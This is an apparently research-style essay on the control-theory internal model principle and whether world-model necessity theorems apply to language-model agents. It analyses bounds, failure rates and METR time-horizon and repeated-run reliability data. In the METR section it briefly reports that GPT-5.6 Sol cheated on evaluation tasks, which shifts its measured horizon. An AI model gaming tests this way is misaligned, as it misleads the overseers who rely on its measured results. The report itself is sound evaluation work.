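High gain stops working if the controller reacts late. Suppose it sets the lamp's power at each step from the error at the previous step, so that $u_{t+1} = Ke_t$. If $gK$ is above 1, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the lamp's flicker grows. The brightness settles only if $gK$ is below 1, and the relative error $1/(1+gK)$ is then more than one half.

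A leaky integrator does better. In steps, its rule is

$$u_{t+1} = (1-a)u_t + ke_t,$$

and the relative error is again $a/(a+gk)$. The brightness settles only if $a+gk$ is below 2, so an error of at most $\eta$ requires $a < 2\eta$. For a 1 per cent error, the controller must keep more than 98 per cent of its stored value from each step to the next.

With the delay, an approximate version of the principle holds again, at least for controllers of this simple form. Good regulation now requires something close to a perfect integrator, because the delay rules out the alternative.

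### Nonlinear plants

In a linear system, a disturbance at one frequency produces a steady response only at that frequency, even after the plant's parameters change. The same oscillator therefore still works. A nonlinear plant can also produce *harmonics*, which are components at whole-number multiples of the original frequency.

In *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2020) prove that, for some plants, no controller with smooth equations and a finite number of variables achieves exact robust regulation, meaning zero error under every sufficiently small continuous change to the plant.

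Their counterexample is the plant $\dot{x} = \sin t + u$, where the aim is to keep $x$ at zero. A controller with one oscillator can do this. Now we add a small disturbance that can be any continuous function of $\sin t$ and $\cos t$. No matter how small we require it to be, it can contain any number of harmonics, each with its own sine and cosine amplitudes. A constant and $N$ harmonics have $2N+1$ independent amplitudes, and the controller must be able to cancel every such signal.

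If the controller has ten variables and the external signal has two, we can vary only 12 starting values. That isn't enough to produce every small signal with six harmonics, because such a signal has 13 amplitudes. Adding variables to the controller doesn't help, because the disturbance can always contain more harmonics.

Constant signals are an exception. If the signal and the changes to the plant are small, the plant still settles to a steady state and an integrator removes the whole error. The proof also leaves open whether discontinuous controllers, or controllers with infinitely many variables, could succeed where smooth finite ones fail.

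A necessity theorem can therefore be empty even when its error bound is strict. It would be true that every smooth finite controller that regulates this plant exactly under all such changes contains a model of the disturbance, but only because no such controller exists. Bin and colleagues conclude that engineers should aim for *approximate regulation*, in which the error eventually stays below some limit. They call this *practical regulation* when tuning the controller can make that limit arbitrarily small.

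### How much of a model is worth having

Astolfi and colleagues study a controller that combines a plain gain $\sigma$, an integrator and $n$ oscillators. The oscillators run at the disturbance's basic frequency and its multiples. For a class of nonlinear plants with period $T$, once $\sigma$ is large enough, they prove two limits on the error that remains:

$$\max_t |e(t)| \le \frac{\psi_1}{\sigma}, \qquad \sqrt{\int_0^T e(t)^2\,dt} \le \frac{\sqrt{\psi_2}}{n+1}.$$

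The constants $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ don't depend on $\sigma$ or $n$, so an engineer can reduce the error either by raising the gain or by adding oscillators. The limit that involves the gain holds even if the oscillators have the wrong frequencies. To guarantee zero error, the controller needs infinitely many oscillators and the exact period.

They also simulated a nonlinear plant with a period of 1, with and without high-frequency noise in the sensor. The table gives the largest error after the system had settled.

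| Controller | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 2 | 1.256 | 1.302 |
| Gain 10 | 0.400 | 0.662 |
| Gain 20 | 0.225 | 0.620 |
| Gain 40 | 0.118 | 0.674 |
| Gain 2 and integrator | 0.307 | 0.392 |
| Gain 2, integrator, 1 oscillator | 0.092 | 0.245 |
| Gain 2, integrator, 2 oscillators | 0.018 | 0.182 |
| Gain 2, integrator, 4 oscillators | below 0.0000001 | 0.173 |
| Gain 2, integrator, 2 oscillators tuned 1% too low | 0.084 | 0.239 |
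| Gain 2, integrator, 2 oscillators tuned 5% too low | 0.204 | 0.382 |

Without noise, gain can substitute for a model. The error is nearly inversely proportional to the gain, so a controller that uses only a gain of a little over 50 should match the controller with one oscillator.

With noise, a high gain no longer substitutes for copying the signal's dynamics, because it amplifies the noise too. If we tolerate an error of 0.7, a plain gain of 10 is enough. At 0.5, none of the plain gains passes, but adding an integrator to the lowest gain is enough. At 0.2, only the controllers with two or more correctly tuned oscillators pass. So, at least among the controllers in this simulation, how much of the signal's dynamics a controller has to copy depends on both the tolerance and the noise.

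Allowing some error can also reduce the number of variables a controller needs from infinite to finite. In the exact linear theory, a controller needs a separate copy of the signal's dynamics for each output it regulates. Humaloja, Kurula and Paunonen (2017), in *Approximate robust output regulation of boundary control systems*, consider waves in a region where the velocity must follow a target at every point along part of the edge. Those points give infinitely many outputs, so exact robust control would need a controller with infinitely many variables. They construct a finite controller that regulates approximately, and give an upper bound on its error. This shows that a finite controller is sufficient, but not what every such controller must contain at minimum.

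### The abstract version

Wonham also worked on a version of the principle that doesn't use linear equations. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) restates its assumptions, which Wonham developed with Hepburn. Under these assumptions, the environment, which Wonham called a "convenient fiction", produces the disturbances and evolves without any input from the plant or the controller.

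Suppose the fan's shadow now falls on the desk every third second, and the lamp compensates perfectly. The error is always zero, so the sensor gives the controller no information, and the controller's next state can depend only on its current one. A controller with two states, "normal" and "bright", couldn't do this, because "normal" would sometimes have to lead to "normal" and sometimes to "bright". The controller needs to cycle through at least three states, one for each second of the shadow's cycle.

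The general argument is short. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the state that follows environment state $x$, and let $\gamma(x)$ be the controller's state when the environment is in state $x$ and regulation is perfect. If two environment states had the same $\gamma$, the controller would behave identically from then on in both cases. A further assumption, *detectability*, rules this out by requiring that different environment states eventually lead to different controller states. Each environment state therefore has its own controller state, and the controller's rule $\alpha_C$ copies the environment's:

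$$\alpha_C(\gamma(x)) = \gamma(\alpha(x)).$$

This version does not assume linearity, but it still requires exact regulation. The argument holds only when the error is exactly zero, because a controller can use even a tiny error as information, as the plain gain does.

Researchers on the Dovetail fellowship, a programme on the theory of agents, have asked whether the abstract principle could serve as a selection theorem. They think it falls well short of one, partly because its sense of "model" may be trivial. The principle also doesn't cover controllers that keep correcting themselves, as most real ones do. We could round small errors down to zero, but in a chaotic system the effects of rounding would grow.

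The principle also doesn't cover how the system reached its good states, or what the controller would do if something pushed the system out of them. It has no measure of partial success. Everything in it is deterministic, and a controller that receives no information can't keep track of a random environment.

The conditions also don't require the controller to affect anything. Two clocks that keep good time satisfy them, so each counts as a model of the other, even though stopping one wouldn't change the other.

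A 2026 proposal from the same fellowship starts instead from the controller's *plan*, which is the state the controller will enter next, given the current state of the whole system. Knowing the plan narrows down the system's next state to those in which the controller is in the planned state. In one example, a system with an imperfect controller ends up cycling through four states. There are 256 possible rules for which of the four states follows which. Only 16 of them are consistent with the controller's plans, and only four if no two states can lead to the same one.

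The proposal defines the controller's internal model as the set of possibilities that remain. This works for bad states as well as good ones and doesn't require perfect regulation. But its author acknowledges that there is nothing to prove, which makes it closer to a definition than a theorem. It doesn't yet include randomness or a measure of performance, so it can't show that better controllers have more accurate models.

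### What carries over to learned policies

The trade-off between reacting and predicting doesn't depend on linearity. A policy that gets prompt feedback on its errors and can correct them with little control effort may do well by reacting strongly, even if it has little ability to predict. Delay and noise make prediction more valuable, which should also hold for trained networks. Figures such as the 98 per cent above, however, are specific to the linear example.

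This also helps explain why Richens and colleagues' theorem still holds when the agent has a moderate failure rate, while the internal model principle fails if there is any error at all. An agent can't revise its choice on a diagnostic goal, so reacting to errors can't replace knowing the probabilities. Many ordinary tasks do allow corrections. If a coding agent can run its tests and try again, its eventual success is weaker evidence that it could have predicted the results.

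The loop-gain formula and the guarantee that one oscillator per frequency is enough both depend on linearity. Trained networks and most of their environments are nonlinear, so we have no reason to expect a separate, recognisable component for each pattern that a policy has learned to cancel.

The principle applies only to a system that is already working well, and a similar restriction applies to learned policies. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model of how an environment responds to any actions from a model of the interaction that actually takes place. In their example, an environment has a hidden switch with two positions. One action resets the switch at random, the other leaves it alone, and each gives a noisy reading of its position.

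A model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because longer and longer runs of readings can produce infinitely many different odds for the switch's position. But a controller that always resets the switch after leaving it alone once or twice encounters only a finite number of these odds. A finite model can predict everything that happens under this controller, but it need not cover what ten readings in a row would reveal. A compact model inside a trained policy might likewise cover only what happens under that policy.

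## Whether a language model is a goal-conditioned agent

Whether a language model meets the assumptions of Richens and colleagues' theorem depends on how people use the model, but some researchers who build language-model agents already cite the theorem as if it covered their systems. For example, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to simulate the environments that language agents work in, takes the theorem to show that general-purpose agents need world models.

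A *base model* has learned only to continue text, one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train a base model further to make a *chat assistant*, which answers users. A *tool-using agent* also issues commands, such as to run a program or open a web page, and reads the results.

| Assumption | Base model | Chat assistant | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is an input | No, the prompt is only text to continue | Yes, in the user's request | Yes, in the instructions |
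| Finite, fully observed state | Yes, if the state is the text in the context window | No, the user's thoughts are hidden | Rarely |
| Stationary environment | Yes | No, users change their minds | Only in a frozen test environment |
| Every state reachable from every other | Only if old text drops out of the window | No, an answer can't be unsaid | Not after an irreversible action |
| Fixed policy | Yes, with fixed weights and settings | Yes, if no memory carries over | Yes, if the tools and surrounding software are fixed too |
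| Deterministic choice | Only if it always picks the likeliest token | Usually not | Usually not |

The base model seems to do well only because its environment is trivial. *From Tokens to States* (2026) describes a language model as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. A theorem about this environment could show only that choosing "cat" adds "cat", which we knew without examining the model. The theorem doesn't cover whatever the model has learned about real cats, which is in its policy.

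### Goals in a prompt

A prompt can express a goal in plain language, which is much more compact than temporal logic. For example, one sentence is enough to describe a counting bet.

However, a language model responds to the wording as well as the goal. If two wordings of the same bet lead to different choices, the policy isn't a function of the goal, and we have to fix one wording or average over several. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models equivalent decisions worded as a probability threshold, as penalties for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was worded as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

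A model may also refuse a goal. If the goal was achievable, the refusal has a failure rate of 1, and a single such refusal makes Theorem 1's bound infinite. An average failure rate is less affected, since refusing 2 per cent of the goals adds only 0.02 to it. But the refusals probably cluster around particular transitions, such as what happens after an attempt to break into a server, and we then can't learn anything about those transitions from the model's choices, even if the model knows them well.

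### Environments that don't reset

A tool-using agent sees only a small part of the computer it works on. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) splits the computer's state into an observed part and a hidden part, and counts a return to an earlier state as successful only if both parts match. For example, an agent that deletes a file and then recreates it may restore what is on the screen but not the file's access permissions.

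The counting bets need many tries from the same state, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. If a second try is impossible, the best achievable success rate on a ten-try bet is zero, so every agent counts as competent at it and we learn nothing from the agent's choice. We could restore the machine from a saved copy after each try, but we couldn't return a person who had read the email to their earlier state.

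Stationarity conflicts with reachability. A website that changes every day becomes stationary if we include the date in the state, but then the agent can never return to an earlier state.

The context window limits the depth of the goals an agent can complete. If each try takes 2,000 tokens and the window holds a million, the agent can fit in 500 tries. That gives a depth of 1,001, slightly less than the 1,057 that Theorem 1 required for the tray with 20 cups. An agent that keeps a tally in a file could handle deeper goals. An agent that runs out of space has a failure rate of 1 on every longer goal, even if all its opening bets are right.

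### Random choices and written reasoning

Language models usually sample tokens at random, so we need the theorems for randomised agents. Always picking the most likely token would remove the randomness, but it would give a different policy from the one people use.

Much of the randomness comes from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. To measure how often a model prefers a bet, we therefore have to rerun the reasoning each time, not just the final answer. Each run also has to start in a new conversation, because the model's earlier bets would otherwise become part of its history.

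This treats the reasoning as part of the policy, which is a choice about where to draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) makes the same choice. The agent receives an observation, writes a thought and then sends an action to the environment. If every token counted as an action, the agent's first action on a diagnostic goal might be the word "Let", whichever bet it went on to make.

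The choice matters more for tools. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), an agent consults a world model to look ahead before it acts. If we count this simulator as part of the agent, the agent contains a world model, but we have learned nothing about the language model. If we count it as part of the environment, consulting it is an action, and the agent can bet well by reading the simulator's output. We should include the tools if we want to know what a whole deployed system can predict, and remove them if we want to know what training put into the network.

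### An agent that can look first

Suppose an agent has never seen the sticky door, but may push it as often as it likes before betting. It pushes 100 times, counts the openings and makes whichever bet would be best if the door's true opening rate equalled the observed rate. For a door that opens 30 per cent of the time, this agent's failure rate is at most about 0.06 on each of the ten-push bets. The same policy would do about as well with a door that opened 60 per cent of the time, so it contains no information about either door. The agent's success shows that it can find things out and turn a count into a bet.

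Theorem 1 formally excludes this agent, because the opening bet has to be its very first action. Ordinary agent tasks seldom have that rule.

Language models can do at least some of this learning. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) gave a model sequences of actions and observations from seven small environments, without naming or describing them. In a block-stacking environment, the model identified one part of the data as a stack and another as the item being held. In the other environments, it repeatedly mistook the marker of the agent's own position for part of the scenery.

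Richens and colleagues also expect that agents will need to do some learning wherever nobody can learn an accurate model in advance. Zhu points out that an agent in an unfamiliar environment benefits from remembering past transitions even when it can see the full state, because those transitions help it learn how the environment works.

A theorem can support a conclusion about stored knowledge only if it restricts what the agent has seen before it bets. The history before the bet, including the prompt, must contain no data about the transition in question, and the agent must have no access to a simulator or a copy of the environment. Nayebi's theorems allow a bet after any history, so they also apply to an agent that has already experimented. In that case, they establish that the agent's memory holds the relevant predictions after the experiment, but the agent may have known nothing beforehand.

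A weaker condition would limit the number of experiments. A hundred pushes of the sticky door give an estimate of its probability with a standard error of about 0.046. If an agent limited to a hundred pushes typically estimated such probabilities to within 0.01, most of its accuracy would have to come from something other than the pushes. We could also test only the agent's ability to learn by choosing the door's probability at random after training, so that stored knowledge can't help.

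### A theorem about following instructions

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) contains the closest thing to a necessity theorem for language models. Its agent carries out instructions such as "pick up the orange block". Each instruction is a single abstract action, and a ready-made control routine handles the movements.

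An action's *intent* is a probability distribution over the sequences of events that the action is supposed to produce. A state *affords* the action if what really happens is close enough to the intent. For example, a state affords picking up a block if the gripper is beside the block, but not if it is across the room. A *partial world model* gives the probabilities of outcomes only for actions in states that afford them.

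The agent's success probability on each task may fall short of the best achievable by up to $\zeta$, which is an absolute difference, unlike the failure rate. The agent may also fall short by more than $\zeta$ on a randomly chosen task with probability $\beta$ (the paper writes $\delta$).

The proof uses the same counting bets as Theorem 1. Occasional misses mean that the agent's answers no longer switch cleanly from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$", so Khetarpal and colleagues choose the switch point that disagrees with the fewest answers. Moving this point one place further from the truth adds a disagreement unless the agent missed that bet. A badly misplaced switch therefore requires many misses close together, and the probability of that falls geometrically with distance. For $n$ tries and $\beta$ below one half, the theorem states that

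$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \phi + \epsilon\big) \le \frac{\rho^{\,n\epsilon}}{1-\rho}, \qquad \phi = \frac12\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}}, \qquad \rho = 2\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}.$$

With 100 tries, $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the chance of an error above about 0.105 is at most 3 per cent. The proof obtains this limit separately for errors in each direction, so the limit for both directions together should be 6 per cent. At $\beta = 0.2$, the same calculation gives a limit above 100 per cent, which is uninformative.

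The theorem suits language models better than Theorem 1 in that it allows complete failure on some tasks and doesn't cover actions that aren't afforded. It still assumes a deterministic policy and an environment where every state is reachable. The proof doesn't depend on the instructions being in English or the agent being a language model.

The assumption most likely to fail is that misses are independent. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that the sticky door opens half the time. With 100 tries, it falls short by more than 0.1 on 19 of the 101 bets, all consecutive, from $r = 31$ to $r = 49$. The recovered probability is then off by 0.2. With a miss probability of 0.19, the formula gives at most about a 14 per cent chance of an error this large, but for this agent the error is certain. Mistaken beliefs about the environment, which we would most like the method to detect, will usually produce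 misses that cluster like this.

Khetarpal and colleagues also prove a result about search. If a task needs one particular sequence of five actions and there are 20 actions to choose from, random search takes 3.2 million attempts on average. Restricting the search to four afforded actions reduces this to 1,024. Leaving out a necessary action would make the task impossible, so they add an adaptive correction that sometimes tries the excluded actions. For five-step sequences, this correction needs at most about 35 times as many attempts as the best fixed correction.

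In the experiments, a simulated robot arm had to move blocks on a table closer together. The "full" model was a text-only language model that predicted the next state from the current state and an action, with four examples in the prompt. In the "partial" version, the language model first listed the afforded actions, following written rules, one of which was that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. In a third version, a program supplied the correct list. Each search was limited to four simulations, and the results are averages over four runs.

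| Blocks | Model | Search score | Simulations needed | Language-model calls | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Full | 0.0 | more than 4 | 40 | more than 10 |
| 3 | Partial | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| 3 | Partial, correct list | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |
| 5 | Full | 0.09 | more than 4 | 40 | more than 10 |
| 5 | Partial | 0.22 | 2.2 | 40 | 5 |

When the policies ran in the test environment with five blocks, the partial model earned an average reward of 1.56 and the full model earned 0.79. With seven blocks, the partial model averaged 0.21 and the full model −0.84, although the partial model's results varied widely (standard deviation 0.62).

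These results suggest that a language model is more useful for planning if it considers only sensible actions. They don't test the theorem about what an agent's policy must encode, because Khetarpal and colleagues asked the language model for its predictions directly and never offered it the bets or calculated probabilities from its choices.

### Recovering a model from a language model's choices

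No published study appears to have given a language model the diagnostic goals or run any of the recovery algorithms on one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers an environment's dynamics from an agent's Q-values, which are estimates of the long-run reward from each action, but it doesn't cover agents that never learn such values. *From Word to World* (2025) trains language models to predict the next state of text environments, which shows what they can predict when asked but not what can be inferred from their choices.

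Smolin and Wilder come closest. They asked each model for three probability judgments and thirteen decisions about each of 500 cases in medicine, the party game Werewolf and social science. The decisions included bets at four different odds, much like Nayebi's threshold bets. A single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, predicted the most capable models' answers well. This number, estimated from one set of answers, correctly ranked 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases on the others. For the best models, the probability they gave when asked directly had over 90 per cent of this predictive power.

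So capable models can make consistent bets, which the recovery method requires. But these were one-off decisions about facts the models' actions didn't affect, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. Consistent bets can also be wrong. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, its behaviour would always count as competent under some false model of the environment. A test therefore needs an environment whose true probabilities we know.

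A small text world would be enough, such as one with five rooms and three levers in each, where each lever sends the agent to one of the rooms with fixed probabilities. The text always names the current room, and every room is reachable from every other. This world has 75 transition probabilities to recover. With 24 tries per bet, $r$ can take 25 values, which makes 1,875 bets. Offering each bet 20 times, each time in a new conversation and without tools, takes 37,500 short questions. With Nayebi's estimator, the standard error from random choices would be at most about 0.023 per probability.

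We would train a copy of an open-weight model on ordinary tasks in this world, but never on counting bets. A task might be to reach a given room within four moves, since without a deadline the model could succeed by wandering. We would train a second copy in a world with the same names but different probabilities, then offer both copies identical bets. If their bets differed in the way the probabilities did, the information must have come from training and not from the names or the wording. The world model recovered from the bets would also have to beat the zero prediction, whose mean error here is 0.2. To measure how much a model can find out for itself, we could let a third, untrained copy pull the levers before betting.

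We would need only the opening bets to recover the probabilities. To measure the failure rate on ordinary tasks, we could compare each copy's moves with those of an optimal policy, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does for a language model in a grid world.

If the trained copies did well on the ordinary tasks but bet badly, that would be evidence against their competence carrying over to the diagnostic goals. It wouldn't show that they hadn't learned how often each lever leads to each room. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that information about the state of a text grid world was often more reliable inside a model than in its behaviour. We would therefore also ask each copy directly how often each lever leads to each room. If the answers were accurate and the bets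 weren't, the recovery method would be underestimating what the model had learned.

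## How reliable frontier agents are and what the bounds then say

Nobody appears to have published a frontier agent's failure rate on counting bets, but there are many measurements of how often agents finish ordinary tasks. These give some idea of which failure rates and goal depths are realistic.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task by how long it takes a human expert. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an agent attempts each one six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The *50 per cent time horizon*, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one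 half.

The 80 per cent horizon is much shorter. These figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
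| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Newer models can do more. In January, Cotra guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the longest 50 per cent horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR updated its estimates in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

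The figures for the strongest models are rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50 per cent horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

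Results from real work are lower. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finish 46 per cent of the research tasks that staff delegate to them and that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's internal data with an extrapolation of METR's results, and puts the company's internal 80 per cent horizon at only about 12 minutes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried those two models and four others on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

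### Running the same task again

We can't tell from a single success rate whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) separates the two by running each of 507 business tasks 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3 per cent of single runs, and its estimated chance of passing all 20 runs of a task was 46.9 per cent. If every run independently had a 58.3 per cent chance of success, the agent would pass all 20 runs on about one task in 50,000. So this agent nearly always succeeds on close to half of the tasks, and most of its failures are on the rest.

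Other models are more erratic. Kimi K3 solved 93.9 per cent of the tasks at least once but had only a 17.6 per cent chance of passing all 20 runs. GPT-5.2, an older model, passed all 20 runs on 44 tasks and none on 77.

Tests with three runs per task show the same clustering. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of coding tasks, models pass two to three times as many tasks at least once as they pass in all three runs. Many of the models fail all three runs on roughly half the tasks. If runs were independent and tasks equally hard, such a model would pass all three runs on less than 1 per cent of tasks, and would pass more than fifty times as many at least once. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests analytical work in several stages. In one category, 11 of its 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts.

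*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes this *outcome consistency* from *trajectory consistency*, which is whether the agent takes similar actions each time. The recovery procedures depend more narrowly on the consistency of the agent's first choice.

### Why these numbers are neither δ nor n

The failure rate $\delta$ compares an agent with the best possible policy, whereas benchmarks report raw success. $\delta$ equals one minus the success rate if a perfect agent would always succeed, which is probably close to true of METR's well-specified tasks but may not be true of real work. If a fifth of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, 46 per cent success overall would mean 57.5 per cent on the feasible ones, and the failure rate on those would be 0.425 rather than 0.54.

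Benchmarks also average over tasks, while Theorem 1 depends on the agent's worst task. If any of the 77 tasks that GPT-5.2 never passed was feasible, the model's worst-case failure rate is probably close to 1.

Human hours are a poor substitute for the depth $n$. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's 228 tasks with 26 AI models and finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, although a half-hour task presumably has more steps than a two-minute one. The hours are also uncertain. When METR (2026) revised the suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a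 factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR also deliberately excludes the kind of length the theorem requires. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work. A bet on 500 pushes of the sticky door has a depth of 1,001, but under METR's rule it counts as a repeated task of a few seconds.

We could still calculate a success rate per sub-goal, but it would depend on how finely we divided the task. GPT-6 Astra's 58.3 per cent becomes 0.95 per sub-goal if a task has ten sub-goals and 0.989 if it has fifty. The best we can do is try a range of values.

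### When every sub-goal can go wrong

Suppose each sub-goal succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, while a perfect agent would never slip. If the agent otherwise plays optimally, its failure rate at depth $n$ is

$$\delta = 1 - q^n.$$

For a transition that happens half the time, Theorem 1's bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2(n-1)\,q^n}}.$$

Greater depth increases $n-1$, which tightens the bound, but decreases $q^n$, which loosens it. At $q = 0.99$ the bound is 0.18 at depth 21, 0.12 at depth 101 and 0.19 at depth 301, and it becomes vacuous at a depth of about 560. The bound is tightest at a depth close to $1/(1-q)$, where the agent fails about 63 per cent of the time.

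The next table gives the lowest bound for several values of $q$. The last two columns use the binomial distribution instead of Chebyshev's inequality, so they give the largest error that can actually occur.

| Success per sub-goal | Best depth for Theorem 1 | Bound | Best depth, binomial | Largest actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.40 | about 15 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 21 | 0.27 | about 21 | 0.15 |
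| 0.99 | 101 | 0.12 | about 61 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 1,001 | 0.037 | about 261 | 0.011 |

Making slips ten times rarer improves the published bound by a factor of only about three, because the lowest bound is proportional to $\sqrt{1-q}$.

The bound for randomised agents is the relevant one for most language models, and it applies only while the failure rate is below one half. At $q = 0.99$, the failure rate passes one half at depth 69, and the lowest bound before that point is about 0.28, at 24 tries. At $q = 0.999$, the failure rate passes one half at depth 693, and the lowest bound is about 0.067.

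Nayebi's theorem for average performance fares worse. With 20 states, an agent with $q = 0.99$ stays below the required average failure rate of 0.05 only up to depth 5, which allows two pushes of the door. At $q = 0.999$ the limit rises to 25 pushes, but the earlier 20-state example needed more than 11,000.

These figures are pessimistic in one respect. The agent in this calculation always bets correctly, but its slips count the same as bad bets in the bounds.

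### Do slips compound like this?

If every hour of human work carried the same independent risk of a fatal error, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of $h$ would succeed on a task of length $t$ with probability $2^{-t/h}$. Its 80 per cent horizon would then be about $0.32h$, making the ratio of the 50 per cent horizon to the 80 per cent horizon about 3.1. In the table of METR's estimates, this ratio is between 4.3 and 10.3. Success therefore falls more slowly on long tasks than it would if the risk were constant and independent.

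The OpenAI figures depart even further from the prediction. If slips were independent, an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 12-minute tasks should succeed between 1 and 11 per cent of the time on tasks of two to four hours. The reported figure is 46 per cent. Naam's 12 minutes is only an estimate, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor to account for the difference.

One explanation is that agents notice and repair many of their slips. In *ResearchGym* (2026), where agents attempted whole AI research projects, about 85 per cent of their tool calls ran without an error. If every error were fatal, only about 4 per cent of sub-tasks that took 20 calls would succeed. The agents completed 26.5 per cent of the sub-tasks, most of which must have taken many more calls than that. (They were much worse at getting good results, and beat the existing baseline in only 1 of 15 runs.)

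Repair can make a large difference. If an agent notices a fraction $c$ of its slips and tries again each time, its effective success rate per sub-goal is

$$q' = \frac{q}{1 - c(1-q)}.$$

Catching nine slips in ten raises a reliability of 0.9 to about 0.989, and one of 0.99 to about 0.999. But in the counting bets, only some slips can be repaired. A robot that takes a wrong turn on its way to the door can turn round, but it can't undo an extra push or change its opening bet.

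The other explanation is that some tasks are beyond an agent and others are easy for it, regardless of their length. METR's results for GPT-5 support this. On tasks near the model's time horizon, it succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks and failed on every run for another third. If each of six runs had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, each of these results would occur on only about 1.6 per cent of tasks.

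Both explanations are probably right, but they have opposite consequences for the theorems. Repair raises $q$ and so improves every bound. If failures cluster on particular goals, an agent may be almost perfect on everything else, but Theorem 1 guarantees nothing if the agent always fails at even one feasible goal. Lu and colleagues' method of certifying one transition at a time suits such an agent better.

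### What an agent this reliable would have to know

Suppose an agent achieves $q = 0.99$ on counting bets in an environment that meets the theorem's assumptions, and that it doesn't sample its choices. No benchmark shows that any current agent does this, but $0.99$ is a plausible guess for an agent that completes fifty-step tasks more often than not.

The published bound implies that such an agent must distinguish a door that opens half the time from one that opens a quarter of the time, but need not distinguish it from one that opens 40 per cent of the time. If an action has several equally likely outcomes, the bound guarantees a smaller error than predicting zero probability for each outcome only when there are at most 19 of them. At $q = 0.95$ the limit is four, and at $q = 0.999$ it is 184. The bound therefore guarantees only a coarse model of common transitions, and only in an environment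 small enough to keep the number of bets manageable.

Rare outcomes can't be recovered at any depth. Each push uses two sub-goals, so an agent with $q = 0.99$ slips on about 2 per cent of pushes. Suppose another agent never slips but always bets that the door won't open at all. If the door opens on fewer than about 2 per cent of pushes, this agent does at least as well as the one that slips, so the theorem allows it and the recovered probability is zero. With a fixed failure rate of 0.1, 75 tries were enough to reveal a one-in-a-hundred outcome, but no number of tries is enough when slips compound.

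Detailed predictions require far more reliable execution. To recover a distribution over 20 equally likely outcomes to within a total variation distance of 0.1, Theorem 1 requires an agent that slips at most once in about 2,600 sub-goals. To reach the accuracy needed for the ten-step plan discussed earlier, the agent could slip at most once in about 260,000 sub-goals.

A tester could avoid most of this by having a program do the pushing after the agent places its bet, as Nayebi's tests already do. Every failure would then be a bad bet, and longer bets would not make slips more likely. A failure rate of 0.1 on bets about 500 pushes would determine a probability near one half to within 0.0025. But the evidence would come entirely from the bets, so the agent's record on week-long software tasks would not contribute to the proof.

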